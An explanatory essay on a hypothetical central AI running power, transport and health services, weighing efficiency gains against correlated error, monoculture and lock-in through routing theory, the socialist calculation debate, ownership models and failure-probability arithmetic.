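# A central AI running critical infrastructure: efficiency, shared beliefs and the risks of centralisation

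## The claim and how it can be tested

A central AI for critical infrastructure is a hypothetical system, either a single AI or many copies of one model, that makes or shapes decisions across several vital services at once. It would schedule a country's power plants, route its traffic and freight, and decide which hospitals received a scarce antibiotic. If it cut power to one district to keep a hospital running in another, it would also explain that choice to the public.

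There are two arguments for building such a system. The first is that a single system that plans power, transport and supply together could get more out of the same fuel, vehicles and staff than separate organisations can. The second is that people would come to agree about the facts if they got their explanations from a single well-informed source.

"Critical infrastructure" means services whose loss would seriously harm a society, such as electricity, water, communications, transport, finance and health care. A 2001 US statute, quoted in ARI's policy paper on securing AI systems, *The Invisible Backbone*, similarly covers assets whose destruction or incapacity would debilitate security, the economy, or public health and safety.

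Any measure of efficiency has to specify a time span. Suppose central scheduling saves 3% of a year's output every year, but once every twenty years the scheduler fails and destroys output worth 60% of a year's total. Over twenty years, the savings and the loss are equal. A study would show a clear gain if it covered only ordinary days and a disastrous loss if it covered only the week of the failure.

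People's beliefs are harmonised when they differ measurably less than before, whether or not they become more accurate. Suppose five forecasters put tomorrow's peak electricity demand at 38, 40, 41, 43 and 45 gigawatts, then consult the same tool and all settle on 41. The spread falls from seven gigawatts to zero. If demand reaches 45, the one forecaster who would have argued for more spare capacity will not have done so.

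Neither part of the claim implies the other. A scheduling program can cut a grid's fuel bill while its customers go on disagreeing about nuclear power. Conversely, everyone can follow the same source and be worse off for it. *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), a paper on the ethics of using one method for every machine-learning task, cites a theoretical result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that an algorithm more accurate than its rivals can leave society worse off once many organisations adopt it. The two parts may even conflict. In *Societal, Economic, Ethical and Legal Challenges of the Digital Revolution* (2015), Dirk Helbing warned that steering a society centrally from data would make people behave alike, and that the loss of diversity would reduce performance. Helbing relied on an analogy with ecosystems that lose species, so his prediction still needs to be tested with measurements.

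Centralisation could weaken pluralism, error correction and the use of local knowledge. Pluralism is the presence of independent institutions, methods and viewpoints that can disagree and act separately. Error correction is the process by which people notice, report, contest and reverse mistakes. Local knowledge is what people on the spot know about particular times and places. It is often hard to put into words, and the economist Friedrich Hayek thought no central planner could collect it. Centralisation could also lead to lock-in, a state in which beliefs, values or institutions become very hard to change. Its extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level.

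### Three arrangements

"One AI running everything" can describe quite different set-ups. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides any working control system into a loop of sensing (finding out what is going on), decision-making (choosing what to do) and intervention (doing it). Asking who performs each step helps to distinguish the set-ups.

A central controller takes in readings from a network, decides what each part should do, and sends orders directly to power plants, signals or warehouses. If it makes a mistake in its reasoning, it sends instructions based on that mistake to every part of the network.

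A shared adviser is a system that many separate decision-makers consult while each still decides for itself. The Electric Power Research Institute in the United States already offers something close to this, a language-model assistant called aLLarMa that sorts control-room alarms by urgency and answers questions about them in plain English (EPRI, 2026). Any utility can try it for free. If fifty control rooms adopted it, the operators in each would still control their own equipment, but they would all be reading summaries from the same program.

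An AI that only advises is in practice a controller if nobody overrules it. ARI cites a review of 74 studies in health care, aviation and the military which found that human oversight gets worse once an automated system offers an answer. Chin and colleagues likewise describe how a person whose job is to check the machine ends up approving whatever it proposes. A test should therefore measure how often operators depart from the AI's recommendation, and whether they do so when it is wrong.

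Infrastructure may also depend on several suppliers whose models are alike. Hospitals might buy from one company and railways from another, with each model running separately. But if the models learned from much the same data, they may fail on the same cases. Error correlation is the degree to which different judges or systems err on the same cases in the same direction. Suppose two systems each miss one fault in twenty. If their misses are independent, both will miss one fault in 400. If they miss exactly the same faults, both will miss one in twenty, and the second system adds nothing as a check.

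The extreme case is monoculture, in which all decisions of one type rely on the same system; its opposite is polyculture. The US standards agency NIST, which ARI cites, uses the phrase "algorithmic monoculture" for the risk that many sectors will fail together because they use the same model. Suppliers with similar systems are not strictly a monoculture, but they can still fail together. They also lack a common planner, so a society that relies on them could take on much of the risk of shared error without getting any of the coordination meant to justify it.

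### How one fault reaches many services

In a common-mode failure, several services fail together because they share one weakness, not because one brought down the others. Fibre-optic cables, power lines and roads often run along the same corridor, as ARI points out, so a single storm or a careless digger can cut all three.

In a cascade, a failure in one service causes failures in others that depend on it. ARI gives the example of large data centres clustered in one region. During a disturbance on the grid, their protective equipment may disconnect them all at once. The sudden drop in demand can then destabilise the regional power system, and the outage can spread to the AI services hosted in those data centres.

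*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the two mechanisms, which have different remedies. Moving the cable away from the power line deals with the shared corridor, while backup power and spare stock slow a cascade. A central AI could produce both kinds of failure, because the model would be a weakness common to every service it ran and those services would still depend on one another. It would also add a circular dependency. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a resilience agenda for AI in infrastructure, observes that AI needs power, water and telecommunications, and that those services are coming to need AI. A system that had to restart the grid would itself need electricity to do so.

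### AI in infrastructure in late 2026

Countries use many separate AI tools in separate sectors, and no single AI runs any country's infrastructure. Banks have used machine learning to catch fraud for more than a decade, according to ARI, and energy companies use it to predict equipment failures and spot odd readings. The US Department of Transportation uses it to predict flight delays. In hospitals, most AI spending goes on paperwork and tasks close to clinical care, and software that writes up consultations gets the largest share.

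Electricity is the best-documented case, and the one where a central controller would matter most. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found American utilities using AI to rank maintenance jobs and forecast demand. Uneven results keep them from going further, as does the difficulty of reconstructing what data a system used and why it acted. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes machine learning as a source of recommendations for human operators. PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, held its first summit on applying AI to its own work in October 2026, according to *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO* (Khan, 2026), by its chief strategy officer.

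*A-CPES* (2026), a proposed design for AI agents in energy systems, describes the work a controller would have to take over. Today's automation performs single tasks when someone runs it. People still decide which problem the software should solve in each cycle and what to do when it finds no feasible solution. They also turn solutions into safely ordered switching instructions and negotiate with outside parties for flexible capacity. No existing tool starts, plans and completes this whole process.

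Pendleton and colleagues make the stronger claim that AI is "becoming essential" to managing the energy grid. The two accounts are compatible if "managing" includes forecasting and maintenance. For the control room, the operators' own descriptions are the better guide, and they describe AI as giving advice. That could change quickly. In July, Larson reported in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) that the US Department of Energy is paying for AI tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. In business computing generally, agents (programs that carry out a series of steps with little supervision) have overtaken software that only answers questions. Agents now account for 80% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026).

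### How few companies supply the models

Chin and colleagues support their worry about lost variety with an estimate that three companies supplied 88% of the enterprise LLM API market by late 2025. In this market, businesses pay to connect their own software to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

The estimate comes from Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, published on 9 December 2025 by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that is an investor in Anthropic. They put Anthropic's share at 40%, OpenAI's at 27% and Google's at 21%. The shares are based on a November 2025 survey of 495 American decision-makers, who reported how much of their AI work ran on each model. The analysts weighted the answers by the size of each business and compared the results with published accounts where available. The combined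 88% is therefore an estimate of spending, inferred from reported use, and covers only US companies.

In November 2026, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic's share at 55%, OpenAI's at 31% and Google's at 9%. These add up to 95%, compared with 77% in the firm's mid-2025 figures for the same three companies (Tully, Das and colleagues, 2025, *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update*). The latest survey covered nearly 400 US decision-makers (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*).

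How concentrated the market looks depends on what is counted. The big AI laboratories take 69% of business spending on putting AI to use, a wider category than API spending because it includes finished applications. Models that anyone can download and run are cheap, so they account for 19% of use but only 4% of API spending. Spending shares therefore make the market look more concentrated than use does.

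Other surveys differ on who is ahead. a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from another venture capital firm, gives OpenAI about 56% of spending, roughly double Menlo's estimate for late 2025. Its respondents, 100 chief information officers at very large companies, expected OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to have shares of 53%, 18% and 18% in 2026, or 89% together, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, asked a narrower question about which company's platform a business mainly uses to run its agents. The same three companies together had 68% among 162 businesses. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but it is much safer to say that three companies supply most American business use of language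 models.

None of these surveys measured control of infrastructure. According to NLR's *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), slides from a US national laboratory, the security rules for the North American grid allowed no cloud service at the time, and the laboratory was planning a language model that could run on the operator's own premises. A utility may well use Claude or ChatGPT to draft reports without giving either any control over its switches. The market figures also describe three competing companies, so they are evidence about the arrangement with several suppliers. Market shares cannot show whether those suppliers' models make the same mistakes.

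### Kinds of evidence

No central AI of this kind exists, so nobody can test the claim directly, and the available evidence bears only on parts of it. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that support for one step in an argument for catastrophe is not support for the whole argument. The same caution applies to arguments for the benefits. For example, fuel savings on a centrally dispatched grid are little evidence of what would happen in hospitals, and no evidence of what people believe.

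| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Economic models of central and local decision-making | Under what conditions does one planner do better than many people acting on what they know themselves? |
| Mathematical models of shared error | How much does a group lose when its members make the same mistakes? |
| Measurements of centrally coordinated services | How much money, fuel or time did coordination save, and compared with what? |
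| Records of failures in shared systems | How far did one fault spread, and how long did recovery take? |
| The history of central economic planning | Which problems came from a shortage of computing power, and which from bad information and bad incentives? |
| Experiments on belief | Does using an AI make people's beliefs more alike, and does it make them more accurate? |
| Measurements of similarity | Do different AI systems err on the same cases, and does the writing of people who use them converge? |
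| Analyses of catastrophic risk | By what steps could a failure or a misuse of one system become impossible to reverse? |

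## Economic models of central and local decision-making

People who each make a sensible choice can still slow one another down, so a planner who sees the whole network can sometimes do better. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the standard example in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do.

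A driver who wants the quickest trip will choose the narrow road, because it never takes longer than the wide one. Everyone reasons the same way, so the narrow road fills up and the average trip takes an hour. If a central router instead sends a fraction x of the drivers down the narrow road and the rest down the wide one, the average trip takes (1 − x) + x² hours. The average is lowest, at 3/4 of an hour, when x = 1/2, with half the drivers taking an hour and half taking thirty minutes.

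This arrangement makes no driver's trip longer, since everyone took an hour before. But each driver on the wide road could halve their own trip by switching, so the saving lasts only if they stay on their assigned road. A central controller could maintain the saving, but a shared adviser might not, because its users decide for themselves.

### What a perfect router could save

Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that Pigou's two roads are the worst case when delays are linear, meaning the time on each road is a fixed amount plus a multiple of its traffic. In a network of any size, drivers who choose their own routes spend at most 4/3 as much total time as they would under the best possible assignment. A perfect router can therefore save at most a quarter of their travel time. If a city's commuters spend 100,000 hours on the road each morning, no routing system,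 however intelligent, could reduce that below 75,000.

The gain can also be zero. If the delay on every road is proportional to its traffic, with no fixed part, drivers who each choose their own fastest route already keep total delay as low as possible.

Coordination is more valuable when delays rise more steeply with traffic. Suppose the narrow road takes x⁴ hours, so that it flows freely until it is nearly full and then jams. Drivers still crowd onto it and average an hour, but the best assignment now averages about 28 minutes. With x¹⁰ the best assignment averages about 17 minutes, and the ratio between the two averages grows without limit as the exponent rises. A central router is therefore most useful on a network that is running close to capacity. Even there, Roughgarden and Tardos found that unguided drivers never spend more time in total than a perfect router would need to move twice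 as many of them.

New capacity can make matters worse when nobody coordinates its use. In a four-road network that the mathematician Dietrich Braess devised in 1968, drivers split evenly between two routes and each trip takes 1.5 hours. If a shortcut that takes no time to drive opens between the routes, every driver uses it and each trip takes two hours. A central router would leave the shortcut empty, keeping each trip at 1.5 hours.

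Tolls could also achieve these savings without a router. In Pigou's example, drivers on the narrow road count the x hours their own trip takes but ignore the delay they cause everyone else there, which adds up to another x hours. A toll worth x hours would make them account for both, and they would then choose the best routes on their own. With traffic evenly split, the narrow road would take half an hour to drive and carry a toll worth another half hour, matching the hour on the wide road, so nobody would gain by switching. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* describes a cruder method, which beats the 4/3 ratio by slowing some links. Both methods require someone to know how each road responds to traffic, but not to direct individual drivers.

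The 4/3 bound is an upper limit on the benefit of central routing, and a generous one, because it compares unguided drivers with a router that knows every delay, makes no mistakes and has its directions followed every time. It also assumes a fixed number of trips and covers only networks of this type, so it can't be applied to a hospital sharing out drugs. Roughgarden and Tardos distinguished losses caused by a lack of coordination from those caused by a lack of information or computing power. Economists had argued about the last two for most of the twentieth century.

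### Computing, gathering and creating knowledge

The socialist calculation debate was about whether a central authority could run a whole economy. People often confuse three obstacles to doing so: computing the best plan from known facts, gathering those facts from the people who hold them, and creating the knowledge that arises only when firms compete. AI helps with some of these more than others.

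In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises (1920) accepted that consumer goods could still have something like prices under socialism. If a beer drinker swapped his soft drinks for a teetotaller's beer, for example, the planners could observe the exchange rate. But steel, coal and machinery would have no prices, because the state would own all of them and nobody would trade them. Mises asked how such a state would decide whether to build a railway. The line would save transport costs but use up iron, coal, labour and machines. Without a common unit, the planners could not add these up and compare the total with the saving, so they could not tell whether the railway was worth building.

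Mises allowed an exception for an economy in which nothing ever changes, though he doubted that one could exist. He also admitted that publicly owned enterprises in a market economy can keep sensible accounts, because they buy and sell at prices set by private trade. An AI running a power grid in such an economy could likewise use the market prices of gas or copper. Mises's objection becomes stronger as a central AI takes over more of the industries it would otherwise buy from, because each takeover removes a market whose prices it had been using.

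Economists had shown that a large set of simultaneous equations describes the right prices for a socialist economy, but Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins objected that nobody could solve thousands of them. In 1936, the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. If factories order 120 tonnes of coal at the current price and mines offer only 100, the board raises the price, and it keeps adjusting until the two amounts match.

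In a later essay, published in 1967 after his death, Lange argued that even this was unnecessary because a computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic calculating machine that was prone to lags and oscillations and might not reach an answer. Soviet and Chilean computing projects were based on the same hope. But Lange conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer and would then have to rely on the market. He also assumed that somebody would first tell the computer what to maximise.

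Technology has done more to overcome the problem of computation than any other obstacle to central planning. Albert and Hahnel, in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics*, consider this part of the debate settled in the planners' favour. They add that it assumed that a planning board knows all resources, every production unit's capabilities and society's goals, and that people carry out its instructions.

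Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that the facts on which a plan would rest are never "given" to a single mind, and that to suppose they are is to "assume the problem away". He accepted that scientific knowledge could be left to a panel of experts, but thought they could not have the knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle, who has an unused skill, or where there is spare stock to draw on when a delivery fails. Such facts go out of date quickly. They also get lost in statistics, because a statistician has to group items that differ in location and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

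Hayek's alternative was the price system. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why it has become scarce. The person on the spot combines the price with local facts that no one else knows. Hayek granted that a mind with all the information could in principle reach the same result, but he thought even that mind would have to give each scarce resource a number showing how much it mattered. Those numbers are close to what Lange meant by the "shadow prices" a planner would calculate.

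One reply to Hayek does not require the centre to know everything. Albert and Hahnel describe a procedure in which the planning board starts out not knowing what each firm can make. It proposes prices, uses the firms' responses to update its estimates of what they can make, and proposes new prices, repeating this until it has a good plan. This partly solves the problem of gathering information, but it works only if firms know their own possibilities perfectly and answer honestly.

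Hayek later emphasised that firms often do not know their own possibilities. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture, compares markets to sporting events and examinations. Nobody would hold a race if they already knew the winner. Firms likewise find out which goods people want, and how cheaply they can make them, by competing. A planner cannot collect these facts in advance because nobody has them yet. Hayek admitted that a computer holding everything anyone knew or could learn would outproduce the market, but he knew of no way to supply it with that knowledge.

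The weakness of this argument is that it is very hard to test. Hayek acknowledged that nobody can measure how well competition discovers facts without already knowing them, and anyone who knew them would not need competition. He resorted to comparing whole societies, which differ in many other ways.

How much each obstacle matters depends on the job. Timetabling trains on existing track is mostly a computing problem. Finding a spare transformer after a storm is a problem of gathering information, because the warehouse foreman may know of one missing from the inventory. A supplier discovers whether households will use electricity at different times by offering them a cheaper tariff for doing so. Hayek believed that economic problems arise only when circumstances change, and the case for central control is indeed strongest for the routine running of familiar equipment.

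### When should the centre own everything?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) use a formal model to examine whether AI has weakened Hayek's argument. They study who should own the assets, since owners decide how to use them. In the simplest version, a headquarters works with two local managers, such as those of two cafés in a chain. The three first agree who will own the cafés. Each then puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Finally, they divide the proceeds, and each receives its average contribution across the possible orders in which the three could join the business. Ownership matters because a manager who owns a café can threaten to leave with it, which raises the manager's share and therefore the reward for effort.

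The result depends on two quantities. The coordination multiplier, λ, is the factor by which an extra bit of effort becomes more valuable when headquarters directs the assets jointly. It is at least 1, where coordination adds nothing. Local autonomy, α, is the value a manager working alone could get from that effort, as a share of what the manager could get working with headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

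Let v be the value of a little extra effort by a manager when the manager and headquarters work together with only that manager's café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the manager's reward for the effort includes λv/6. If the managers own them, it includes v/6 + αv/2, where αv/2 comes from the option of walking away. The rest of the reward is the same either way. Central ownership therefore gives managers the stronger incentive when λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters' own incentives are never weaker when it owns the cafés, so if α = 0.2, central ownership is better for any λ above 1.6.

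Hayek's argument applies when each café is useless without knowledge that only its manager has. Even if headquarters owned both cafés, it could run only one of them with one manager's cooperation. Owning the second café therefore adds nothing to what headquarters and that manager can produce together, so headquarters' incentives are the same whoever owns the cafés. The managers' incentives are stronger if they own the cafés, so local ownership is better however large λ is.

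Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI undermines this result by making local knowledge transferable. Sensors and sales records capture what a shopkeeper used to keep in her head, and models learn the habits of skilled workers from transcripts of their work. Once headquarters can acquire the knowledge along with the café, the original condition applies again. Coordinating through a centre is also simpler. By their count, 100 units need 9,900 links if they all deal directly with one another, but only 100 if they go through a hub.

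A centre must also be able to process what it receives. Let N be the number of local units and K the number that headquarters can process in time to act. If the units are alike, central ownership is better whenever

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With N = 2 and K = 2 this gives the earlier condition, λ > 1 + 3α. For 100 units, it gives these thresholds:

| Units the centre can process (K) | Threshold for λ if α = 0 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.2 | Threshold for λ if α = 0.8 |
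|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 12.0 | 18.2 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

Processing capacity, K, matters far more here than local autonomy. With α at 0.2, if the centre can handle only ten of the 100 units, coordination has to make effort twelve times as valuable for central ownership to be worthwhile. If the centre can handle all 100, a gain of about 20% is enough. AI that reads more data in each decision cycle raises K, so better AI can make central ownership worthwhile even if the benefits of coordination stay the same.

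The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose λ is 2 and the centre can process 50 of the 100 units. The threshold is then 2.4, so λ falls below it, but this does not prove that local control is more efficient. Central ownership might still be better, for instance if headquarters' own effort counts for much more than the managers'.

The thresholds are also high partly because headquarters must own either every unit or none. At K = 10 it owns all 100 units but can direct only ten, and those ten have to make up for the other ninety. A sensible headquarters would take over only the ten it can direct. If those ten formed a separate system, the condition would be λ > 1.24. This supports partial centralisation, such as one controller for a regional grid, but not a single controller for power, transport and hospitals together.

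λ multiplies the value of extra effort, so a 3% fuel saving from central scheduling does not mean that λ is 1.03. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig do not estimate λ or α for any industry, but they offer evidence that control has been moving towards the centre as computing has improved. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used a system to direct when each store mixed dough and handed out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987. The market share of the four largest American retailers has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. These cases fit the theory, but big firms also grow through mergers and bargaining power, so a larger market share does not prove greater efficiency.

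For infrastructure, the model's largest omission is shared error, the chance that one fault at headquarters spoils decisions in all 100 units at once. Raising K can only help in the model, because a unit under central direction always gets the full benefit of coordination. But each unit the centre takes on is also exposed to the centre's mistakes. A government could not judge from even a precise estimate of λ whether the gain was worth that exposure.

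### Why some decisions would stay local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give several reasons why control might stay dispersed even if AI made every decision. Signals take time to travel and links fail, so a local device can outperform a distant controller when a decision is needed within milliseconds. Rovers on Mars have to operate autonomously because instructions from Earth take minutes to arrive. On a power grid, the equipment that disconnects a faulty line cannot wait for a response from a remote data centre.

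Neither contracts between people nor instructions to machines can cover every possible event, so whoever is on the spot needs some freedom to act when something unforeseen happens. AI systems also learn best from common situations and may fail in rare ones, where people have held an advantage. Laws may reserve some decisions for licensed professionals or forbid pooling data, and people may want a human judge or pilot.

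Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect cases that favour local decisions to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, though they note that local decisions may be especially valuable in turbulent times. For infrastructure, the share of the economy is a poor measure of these cases' importance, because rare conditions may last only a few hours in a decade and still cause most of the damage.

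### Objections to planning by AI

Some critics deny that AI can capture local knowledge. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay, gives the example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong when a business owner asks for more time to repay a loan. She is responding to his posture, the rhythm of his speech and her memory of earlier meetings, but she could not list these cues if asked. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use but cannot fully put into words.

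The obvious reply is that a machine does not need a loan officer to list the cues she uses. The philosopher Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea of tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory could not replace, and cars now drive themselves. The Cosmos Institute answers that driving takes place in a physically constrained setting, whereas lending depends on reading people's intentions, and that AI does poorly at complicated social games. That argument may not hold for long, because it depends on the weaknesses of current models. The Institute's essay makes a better argument, which is that somebody decides what to record. If the training data include the transcript and the outcome of the loan but leave out the handshake, a more powerful model will not recover the handshake. More sensors would help, but people would still have to guess which ones mattered. This objection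 is stronger for some parts of infrastructure than others. Meters already record the flow through a pipe, but they may not record that a particular valve sticks in cold weather, which the engineer who looks after it knows.

Truthful reporting is a separate problem, because people may have reason to lie about what they know. *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem* (Zou, 2025) lists this and the gaming of metrics among the difficulties that AI does not remove. Suppose a central AI has 80 doses of an antibiotic and divides them in proportion to what hospitals say they need. One hospital needs 60 and another needs 40. If both are honest, they get 48 and 32. If the first claims to need 120, it gets 60 and the second gets 20. If the second also doubles its figure, the shares return to 48 and 32, but the AI will plan its next order as if patients needed 200 doses instead of 100.

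An AI planner could check hospitals' claims about what they need against patient records and catch many lies that a human office would miss, but staff who know what it checks can change what they record. Markets partly discourage exaggerated requests by making buyers pay for what they ask for. This works better for electricity than for antibiotics, since few people want antibiotics to go to the richest hospital. Where payment is unacceptable, a planner has to rely on audits and penalties, with or without AI.

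Even with perfect information, a planner has to decide what to aim for. Lange treated this as a decision to make before the computing began, and suggested maximising the growth of national income. Hayek thought no single scale of values existed for a whole society, and saw it as a strength of markets that people with conflicting aims can trade without agreeing on them. Mises acknowledged that prices are also incomplete. For example, the accounts of a waterworks don't include the beauty of the waterfall it might spoil.

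Agreeing on an objective is often manageable for a single service. Most people would accept that a grid should meet demand at the lowest cost within safety limits. A system that ran several services would have to weigh an hour of delay for 10,000 commuters against an hour of backup power for a clinic, and no amount of data can settle that choice. Elected bodies could set the weights, as they already do roughly through budgets. An AI that led people to share the same factual beliefs would not remove the problem, because two people can agree on every fact about the commuters and the clinic and still disagree about which should come first.

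Exchange also changes preferences. The Cosmos Institute recalls that Sony's surveys found no demand for a cassette player that could not record. Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979, and people found that they wanted one. No survey could have revealed this preference beforehand, because the product helped to create it. Lange had noticed the same thing about television but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that today's prices reflect today's wants and are therefore a poor guide to long-term investment, which planners should decide instead.

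Both are right that existing data cannot reveal what people will want in the future. They disagree about who should decide which untested ideas to back. A central AI could run its own trials, perhaps more cheaply than firms can. But Morita had to overrule only his own company, whereas under a single planner no one else could try an idea that the planner rejected. Competition does not guarantee good results either. *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure* (2013) argues that innovation has unpredictable consequences, so rapid discovery by markets does not prove that they serve the common good.

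Critics and supporters of AI planning sometimes argue about different proposals. The Cosmos Institute warns that a society which dismantled its price system would be making an irreversible bet, and it puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to try. This is a fair answer to people who want AI to replace markets altogether, but it has much less force against an AI that runs the trains and buys its electricity at the market price. Zou, who defends Hayek, accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning in firms, platforms and governments, and holds that it works best when competition and market prices surround it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig write mostly about firms, so they disagree with Zou less than it seems.

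The economist Daron Acemoglu warned in Project Syndicate in 2023 that better information would not reduce the danger of central planners abusing their power. Stalin had enough information, and he used it to take as much grain from Ukraine as he could. The resulting famine, which killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s, was not due to miscalculation. A more capable planning system would have helped him take the grain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that economic centralisation can bring political centralisation, but their efficiency condition does not include who controls the headquarters.

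Acemoglu also doubted that the market alone would keep knowledge dispersed, because a large share of humanity might come to get its information from the same model. He therefore drew the opposite of the usual lesson from Hayek and called for regulation to protect decentralisation. In 2023 he was worried about Google and Microsoft. The leading companies have since changed, but three still account for most American business use of language models. Hayek's price system works because buyers and sellers know different things and act on them separately. If a thousand firms all ask one model what tin will cost next year, they may still trade with one another, but the price they reach will reflect much less knowledge than if each firm had made its own forecast.

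## Mathematical models of shared error and lost diversity

Separate forecasts are valuable partly because their mistakes tend to cancel out. A thousand firms that all rely on one model give up this benefit, but they lose less if their own mistakes would have been similar to each other anyway.

Suppose n people estimate tomorrow's peak electricity demand. Nobody is biased, so each person's errors average zero over many days. Each person's error has variance σ² (the average of its square). The errors of any two people have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same error. The variance of the sum of their errors is made up of n individual variances of σ² and n(n − 1) shared terms of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average estimate:

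σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

Adding people shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but leaves ρ unchanged. The average of m independent estimates would have variance σ²/m, so the crowd is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. For 100 people who are each typically off by 2 gigawatts, this gives:

| Correlation (ρ) | Independent people the crowd is worth | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.20 GW |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.91 GW |
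| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.79 GW |

Even a modest correlation between people's errors removes most of the value of a large crowd. At ρ = 0.2, a crowd of any size is worth at most five independent people, and going from 100 people to 1,000 only raises the figure from 4.8 to 4.98. For a crowd of 100, halving the correlation to 0.1 raises it to 9.2. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of AI models, though their correlation has to be measured.

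### When one system beats the crowd

If the correlation between people's errors is ρ = 0.2, the average of 100 people's forecasts has an error variance of 0.208σ². A single AI is more accurate than that average if its typical error is less than about 46% of one person's. The threshold is 10% if the people's errors are independent and about 90% if ρ is 0.8, so the case for replacing many forecasters with one system is strongest where the forecasters already make similar errors.

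A crowd of forecasters is still worth keeping when an AI is more accurate than the crowd. Suppose the AI's error variance is 0.1σ², about half the crowd's, and its errors are uncorrelated with the crowd's. The best weighted average of the two gives the AI about two-thirds of the weight and has an error variance of 0.068σ², about a third lower than the AI's alone. This gain disappears if the forecasters see the AI's answer before making their own forecasts, because they then adopt its errors.

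People can lose their independence without any AI, by watching one another. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) gives an example in which people take turns drawing three marbles from a bag and announcing whether they think it holds more red or more blue. If you draw two blues and one red but the person before you said "red", that person must have drawn at least two reds, so your draw and theirs together contain at least as many reds as blues. If one or two more people before you have also said "red", you will say "red" as well, and so will everyone after you. A hundred announcements may then contain little more information than the first two draws, even though everyone reasoned correctly. When experimenters put people in this situation, the groups wasted much of the information they had.

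The formula also assumes no common bias. If all 100 forecasters have forgotten the same new data centre, averaging their forecasts won't correct the error. And the formula describes a decision that rests on one pooled estimate, whereas regional control rooms normally act on their own. The outcome then depends on how many of them go wrong at the same time.

### Average loss and joint loss

Suppose a country has ten regional control systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in any year. The alternative is one shared system that is ten times as reliable but takes all ten regions down when it fails.

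| | Ten independent systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a given system fails | 1% | 0.1% |
| Expected regional failures per year | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Chance that two or more regions fail in the same year | 0.43% | 0.1% |
| Chance that three or more do | 0.011% | 0.1% |
| Chance that all ten do | 1 in 100 billion billion | 0.1% |

On average, the shared system is ten times better, and it makes two regions less likely to fail in the same year. But it makes a failure of three or more regions about nine times as likely, and a national failure, which would otherwise never be expected, can be expected once in a thousand years.

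The shared system is the worse choice only if losing all ten regions at once does more than ten times as much harm as losing them one at a time. Suppose one regional failure does 1 unit of harm. Failures of the independent systems then do 0.1 units of harm a year on average. For the shared system, the yearly average is 0.001 times the harm of a national failure, which is higher only if a national failure does more than 100 units of harm, ten times the total from ten separate regional failures.

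That threshold is high, but some failures could meet it. A region that fails alone can borrow power, repair crews and hospital beds from its neighbours, but in a national failure the neighbours have failed too. Records of outages are the best guide to how much longer recovery then takes. A government might also reasonably refuse to decide by average cost if the country might not recover from the worst case.

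The comparison also makes the ten regional systems look better than they are, because it assumes that they fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each region's risk comes from a flaw that all ten systems share. All ten will then fail together in 0.1% of years, exactly as often as the shared system. The country will have paid for ten systems and had ten times as many regional failures, with no extra protection against a national one.

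*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how machine-learning models come to share such flaws. Models trained on the same data will all lack whatever information the data leave out.

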